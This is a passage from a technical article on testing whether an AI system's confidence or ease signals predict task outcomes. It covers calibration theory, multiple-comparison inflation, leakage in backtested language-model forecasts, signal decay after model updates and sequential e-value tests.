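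An evaluator can sometimes find this fault without waiting for new tasks. Predicting each stored task's outcome from the other four tasks of its kind gives an expected Brier score of 0.263. However, leaving cases out like this can't reveal whether someone chose the signal after seeing the record, whether later information leaked into the readings, or whether conditions have since changed.

### Calibration without knowledge

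A system that keeps correcting itself can look calibrated for another reason, which statisticians have studied since the 1980s. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) considers a coherent forecaster, whose probabilities obey the laws of probability and who updates them on each day's news. He proves that such a forecaster is certain of being calibrated in the long run on any infinite set of test days, provided each day is selected using only information available beforehand.

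Dawid thought it was a problem for the theory of coherence that a coherent forecaster must blame bad luck even if 80% of daily temperatures turn out to be above the forecaster's medians. The theorem concerns what the forecaster believes, so it implies nothing about how a finite record will look. An AI system's assurance that its probabilities are calibrated can't replace checking them against outcomes.

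The condition on choosing test days matters in practice. Matta and colleagues point out that a calibrated signal appears miscalibrated if the evaluator looks only at the model's wrong answers. That would be true of any signal that gave those answers some chance of being right. An evaluator who wants to check a subgroup fairly has to define it by something known in advance, such as the task type.

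Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, shows that no fixed forecasting rule is calibrated on every possible sequence. Whatever the rule, the probability of rain could depend on the forecast. When the forecast is 50% or less, the probability is 50 percentage points higher than the forecast. When the forecast is above 50%, the probability is one minus the forecast. It then rains on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast and on 20% of the days with an 80% forecast. Dawid gave a simpler example the same year, in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%.

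Tasks are not usually designed to defeat a forecaster, so a frozen map can still succeed on real cases despite Oakes's result. The result implies that success depends on some regularity continuing.

Randomising changes the result. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, show that a forecaster who picks forecasts partly by chance can be calibrated on any sequence without knowing anything about the weather. Their later survey, *Calibration* (2011), proves this by treating forecasting as a game against nature:

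1. The forecaster may announce only 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. The forecaster's loss is the calibration score, which is the average squared gap between forecasts and observed frequencies.
2. If nature announced its strategy first, even a random one, the forecaster could work out each day's probability of rain and round it to the nearest permitted value. Over a long enough sequence, the expected loss would be at most about 1/k.
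3. By the minimax theorem of game theory, if the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy of nature, there is also a single random strategy that does equally well against all of them. The forecaster can use it without knowing what nature will do.

The proof requires k to be much smaller than the cube root of the number of forecasts. For forecasts in steps of 10 points, that means far more than 1,000 cases, so the theorem guarantees little for a log the size of the worked record. The theorem also requires a forecaster that adapts to outcomes as they arrive. A frozen map can't adapt, and preventing such adaptation is one reason to freeze it.

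The theorem shows that even perfect long-run calibration isn't evidence of knowledge. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of weather that alternates between rain and no rain. A forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. One who says 75% on wet days and 25% on dry days is miscalibrated but identifies every wet day, and has a better Brier score of 0.0625. Foster and Hart conclude that evaluators should test expertise with the Brier score instead of calibration alone.

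Foster and Hart also show that a forecaster can remove the error caused by miscalibration with a simple procedure. It replaces each new forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by as much as correcting the forecasts after all the outcomes are known, even if the weather follows no stable pattern. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) surveys a family of algorithms that also produce forecasts by correcting past errors and achieve many kinds of calibration.

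These guarantees help little when there are only a few cases per forecast. If the module with 200 kinds had forecast the second to fifth tasks of each kind from the earlier ones, its expected Brier score would have been 0.319. An evaluator who had logged those forecasts at the time would have seen the problem, which is not visible in the finished table.

### Tests that an uninformed forecaster can pass

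More detailed calibration checks can expose faults that simpler ones miss. In an example from Foster and Vohra's survey, two dry days always alternate with two wet ones. A constant forecast of a 50% chance of rain is calibrated overall, on odd days and on even days. But it fails a check on the days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. The survey also describes a forecasting scheme that stays calibrated on every subset in a countable list, including all those that a computer program could define from past outcomes.

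Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extends the problem beyond calibration. Suppose a test ends after a finite number of forecasts and passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities at least 95% of the time. Then some random strategy that doesn't use those probabilities also passes at least 95% of the time, whatever the sequence. This again follows from the minimax theorem, because a forecaster who was told how the sequence would be generated could pass that often by reporting the true probabilities.

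Sandroni's theorem applies to finite records, but it requires a strategy designed to pass a known test. An ordinary probe or alarm has no such strategy, so the theorem doesn't imply that a useless signal is likely to pass. The risk of a useless signal passing is more realistic for a system that developers repeatedly train against the same evaluation.

Later work restores some of a test's power by changing what the tester knows or asks for. Comparing forecasters is the most useful change in practice. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) checks calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. If one expert says 40% and another says 30% on the same days, the observed frequency can't match both. An expert who knows the true probabilities always passes this test in the long run. When such an expert is also being tested, any given strategy a false expert uses will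 fail, except under a set of true processes that is small in a technical sense.

In the worked record, a constant forecast of 70% is calibrated over all 1,000 tasks. But 80% of the 600 tasks to which the mapped ease signal gives 80% succeed, and 55% of the other 400 do, so the constant forecast is too low for the first group and too high for the second. This doesn't prove that 80% is the best possible forecast for each of the 600 tasks, since a third signal might divide them further.

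Other approaches restrict the process or the forecaster:

- **Order doesn't matter.** Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, construct a test that a false forecaster can't manipulate when the data are exchangeable, meaning that every reordering is equally probable. Tasks drawn at random from a stable population meet this condition, but a log in which the work gradually becomes harder does not.
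- **Computation is limited.** Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, describe a quick test that an uninformed forecaster can fool only by solving a hard computational problem, such as factoring large numbers. Their test shows that manipulation can be impractical, but it isn't meant for real forecasts.
- **The tester can wait.** Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, construct a test that rarely rejects the truth and that no strategic forecaster can manipulate. According to the survey, tests of this type use the whole forecasting rule, including what it would have predicted in other circumstances, or may take extremely long to expose a fraud.
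- **The forecaster commits to a date.** The survey describes a test by Nabil Al-Najjar and colleagues in which the forecaster names a date by which it will have learned enough to predict future frequencies sharply. If the process is one that a forecaster can learn in this way, an uninformed forecaster can't pass.

Submitting a frozen map resembles the last two approaches in that the evaluator can inspect the map's output for any reading and the developer can't adjust it after the test begins. The evaluator can then use proper scores to compare the map with the base rate. Foster and Vohra note that such scores are good for comparing forecasters but can't validate one in isolation, because the best achievable score depends on an unknown process.

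### Selection among many signals

No one has to manipulate a test for a useless signal to pass it. Suppose a team tries 40 signals, none of which predicts anything, and keeps those that beat chance at the 5% level. Each signal has a 95% chance of failing. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.87

On average, two of the 40 signals will pass. If all 40 were copies of one another, the chance that at least one passes would be only 5%. For overlapping signals, that chance is usually between 5% and the chance for independent signals.

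The winning signal's score also exaggerates its accuracy. If 40 independent signals were useless and each fired on 60% of tasks, the best of them would have an expected AUROC of about 0.62 on 100 tasks with 70 successes, close to the ease signal's 0.643. On 1,000 tasks, the expected AUROC would be about 0.54, so a larger log reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it.

One correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of signals, which here gives 0.125%. This keeps the chance of any false pass to at most 5%, even if the signals overlap, but it can reject weak signals that are useful. Alternatively, the team can choose the best signal on old tasks and test it once on new ones. A useless signal has a 5% chance of passing this second test, however many candidates the team tried.

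The count has to include every version that someone tried, such as different prompts, thresholds, layers, calibration maps and definitions of success. Versions with similar readings, such as probes on neighbouring layers, count for less than independent attempts, but trying them still raises the chance that one scores well by luck.

### Later information in back-dated forecasts

Waiting for outcomes takes time, so researchers often use backtesting, which means asking a current model to forecast past events as if they hadn't happened yet. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways backtesting can reveal the answer.

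The choice of questions can give away the answers when a forecaster is tested on past events. Suppose someone in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that the question had been resolved by 2025 can rule out "yes", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that early resolution gave away the answer to at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another. Questions written afterwards from news reports contained other clues, and on one such set even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time.

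Search engines are another source of leakage. Pages can change without a new publication date, and current search rankings reflect which old pages later became important. A search for "wuhan" restricted to dates before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Removing pages that mention later events doesn't correct the ranking.

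Stated training cutoffs are also unreliable. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When the researchers' prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it produced the correct date, 15 November. The researchers caution that this may have been a guess, since news reports in October had already discussed a visit. The model's release date is a safer limit, provided that nobody later adds news to its instructions.

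For a coding agent, the equivalent mistake is to ask a new model how easy last year's tasks look. Its training data may include the finished code, the bug reports that followed or a discussion of why someone reverted the change. Its readings would then predict the outcomes of those tasks better than those of tasks nobody has attempted.

Even partial memory can have a large effect on the score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leaked forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast and the outcome, with weight w on the outcome. The remaining error is 1 − w times the honest error, so the Brier score falls by a proportion of

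1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

If an honest forecast is 60%, the event happens and w is 0.5, the leaked forecast is 80%. The Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.04, which is three quarters of the improvement that perfect memory would give.

Zhang and Stadie measured the effect directly by training two copies of a Qwen model on the same material, except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes of forecasting questions. That copy's Brier score was better than the other's by about 0.01 with one such document per question, about 0.04 with 16, and 0.063 with 64. The copies showed no clear difference on questions without documents. The mapped ease signal beats the base rate by 0.015, so a modest leak could account for a gain of that size.

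The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this can't separate leakage from legitimate knowledge, because a model also knows more about the background to events near its cutoff. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their documented cutoffs. Four still did significantly better on the older of these questions, by up to 0.061, although they could not have memorised the answers. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either, since a change in question difficulty can offset its effect.

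They address this by bringing in outside information. One method looks for a sudden jump in scores at a known cutoff, assuming that scores would change gradually if the model hadn't already seen the outcomes (leakage). Another compares the model with a similar one that can't have seen them. When they compared GPT-5.5 with archived forecasts from related models, they found a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with an interval of 0.057 to 0.124. However, only 60 questions came from before the cutoff, and a comparison with other companies' models gave a smaller jump that was not significant. Tests of several other models found no significant leakage, but could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11.

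### When the model changes

A signal can pass a fair test and later become less reliable. The clearest evidence is an experiment by Fu and colleagues. Training on new facts lowered the AUROC of feeling of knowing in six of seven models, although accuracy rose in all seven. AUROC fell by 0.22 in Qwen2.5-3B but by only 0.016 to 0.042 in the other five. In the seventh model, Qwen2.5-14B, it rose by 0.004.

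The errors went in different directions. After training, some models more often predicted that they couldn't answer questions they would have answered correctly. Larger Qwen models tended to predict that they could answer questions they then got wrong. So adding the same constant to every model's readings would not correct them all.

A simple repair is to train the model's judgment again after its knowledge has changed. This raised AUROC above its original level in all seven models, by 0.02 to 0.25, and kept most of the gain in accuracy. Fu and colleagues also propose a more elaborate method with three stages:

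1. The model writes its own answers to questions about the new facts. Training corrects only the wrong part of each answer, which disturbs the model's judgment less than training on standard answers.
2. The researchers save copies of the model during this training. They then train a separate add-on to judge whether each copy can answer each question, so that the judgment follows the model's changing knowledge.
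3. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for judging correctly and then either answering or explaining why it can't.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with 5,000 trivia questions for the update and 1,000 others held back:

| Model on held-out questions | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.2% | 0.688 |
| Ordinary update | 54.6% | 0.519 |
| After stage 1 | 67.9% | 0.603 |
| After stage 2 | 69.9% | 0.770 |
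| After stage 3 | 69.2% | 0.809 |

The ordinary update raised accuracy on the 5,000 training questions from 68% to 87% but lowered it on the new ones, so it too had fitted only its own history. Most of the repair to the signal came from the second stage. The result is less impressive compared with an existing method for training confidence, which reached an AUROC of 0.810 on the original model, although that model's accuracy was then only 62.2%. Even after all three stages, the model labelled as known 43% of the questions it got wrong.

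Fu and colleagues then made three updates in a row. The judgment add-on's AUROC stayed at about 0.80 when they retrained it each time, but fell from 0.798 to 0.776 and then 0.754 when they froze it after the first update. The decline was gradual, so someone who checked only whether the signal still beat chance would have missed it.

### The tests in order

| Test | What passing shows | What failing shows |
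|---|---|---|
| Forward test | The map still fits cases that arose after it was frozen | The original fit was partly luck, or conditions changed |
| Comparison with the base rate | The forecast is better than knowing the overall success rate | The forecast adds nothing, or there are too few cases to tell |
| Shuffled signal | Readings and outcomes are related by more than chance | The same procedure may do as well on noise |
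| New task types | The signal carries over to the types tested | The signal or its map depends on familiar tasks |
| Re-test after an update | The signal works in the new version | The map or the source needs repair |
| Sequential test | The evidence is strong despite repeated checks | The evidence is not strong enough yet |

Before the first new task, the evaluator fixes and saves the prompt or probe, the model version, the threshold, the calibration map and the outcome rule. They also write down the main score and how many tasks the test will include. Otherwise, someone can change the signal after a bad week and count only the results that follow.

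In the forward test, each reading must be recorded before its outcome occurs, and acting on the signal must not affect the outcome. A random half of the old log can't replace this test, because both halves come from the same period, involve the same tools and may contain attempts at the same task. If calibration gets worse but AUROC holds, a new map from readings to probabilities may be enough. If AUROC also falls, the source may have become less informative.

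The evaluator should compare the signal with a constant base rate that was also frozen, such as the old success rate of 70%. The new success rate is a useful second reference, because a signal can beat an outdated constant merely by reflecting a change in the average. If the ease signal is as good as in the worked record, its Brier score should be 0.015 better than the constant's. Detecting that difference with 80% probability takes about 450 new tasks. It takes fewer to show that the module with 200 kinds is overfitted. On one new task of each kind, its expected Brier score is 0.042 worse than the constant's, with a margin of error of about 0.027.

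In a permutation test, the evaluator randomly reassigns the readings to tasks, keeps the outcomes in place and recomputes the score. After 999 shuffles, the evaluator calculates the p-value by adding one to the number of shuffles that score at least as well as the real signal and dividing the total by 1,000. If a task has more than one reading, its readings must stay together in each shuffle.

When the evaluator fits a map to the same record, they must refit it after each shuffle. Shuffling the 200 kinds and recomputing their success rates gives an average Brier score of 0.168, the same as the module's, so the test shows without any new tasks that the module is only fitted to its history. The test doesn't detect leakage, because a leaked reading really is related to the outcome. It also doesn't show whether the signal adds anything to a simple reference such as the step number. Shuffling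 within each task type at least removes the credit for telling easy types from hard ones.

Beating a shuffled signal is also easier than beating the base rate. The unmapped ease signal, whose forecasts are either 95% or 50%, has a Brier score of 0.2095, while its shuffled version would score about 0.26. The signal would easily pass the shuffle test, although it is hardly more accurate than a constant forecast of 70%.

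One test is to try the signal on new types of task. Sarfati and colleagues did this with probes for mathematics, which they trained on 3,999 problems after removing duplicates of the test problems. They then applied the frozen probes to harder competition problems. Passing such a test is evidence that the signal works on the task types tested, but not on every future task. A signal that fails can still be useful on familiar types, as long as the system can recognise them.

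Some checks on new material don't need outcomes. Matta and colleagues use questions with two steps. If a model is told the answer to the first step, its confidence in the rest should not be lower than its confidence in the whole question. Confidence measured by how often repeated answers agreed broke this rule in 31% of cases. Stated confidence broke it in only 4.9%, mainly because it was nearly always close to 100%. Passing this check is therefore only weak evidence in a signal's favor, but failing it shows that the readings can't all be coherent probabilities.

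The evaluator should test again after every update, including changes to the prompt, tools or time limit. Each test should run the old and new versions on the same fresh tasks, since a difference between two periods could come from the tasks. A reused test set gradually becomes less useful, because developers learn what it contains and its answers can enter the training data.

**Continuous checking calls for a sequential test.** An ordinary 5% test is valid only if you check the result once, at a planned time. With ten evenly spaced checks, the chance that a useless signal passes at least once rises to about 19%. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) avoids this problem with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the claim under test is false.

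A simple version works like a series of bets. The evaluator starts with 1 and, after each task, multiplies by the probability that the signal gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability that the base rate gave it. For the mapped ease signal, the multipliers are:

| Reading | Task succeeds | Task fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ease fires | 0.80/0.70 = 1.14 | 0.20/0.30 = 0.67 |
| Ease does not fire | 0.55/0.70 = 0.79 | 0.45/0.30 = 1.50 |

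If every task has a 70% chance of success regardless of the reading, the expected multiplier is 1. The chance that the running product ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the evaluator checks it. If ease is as informative as in the worked record, the product should reach 20 after about 85 tasks.

That is far fewer than the 450 tasks for comparing Brier scores because the question is easier. The bets test whether the readings carry any information when the base rate is known to be 70%, not whether the forecast scores better than the constant. Henzi and Ziegel's e-values compare the scores of two forecasts without assumptions about how the outcomes are produced. Yo Joong Choe and Aaditya Ramdas developed a related method that gives an interval for the average difference in scores, which stays valid however often the results are checked.

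A product below 20 doesn't show that the signal is useless, since more tasks may raise it. To watch for decay, the evaluator can run a second test for evidence that the constant now scores better than the signal. After a model update, both tests should start again from 1, because evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one.
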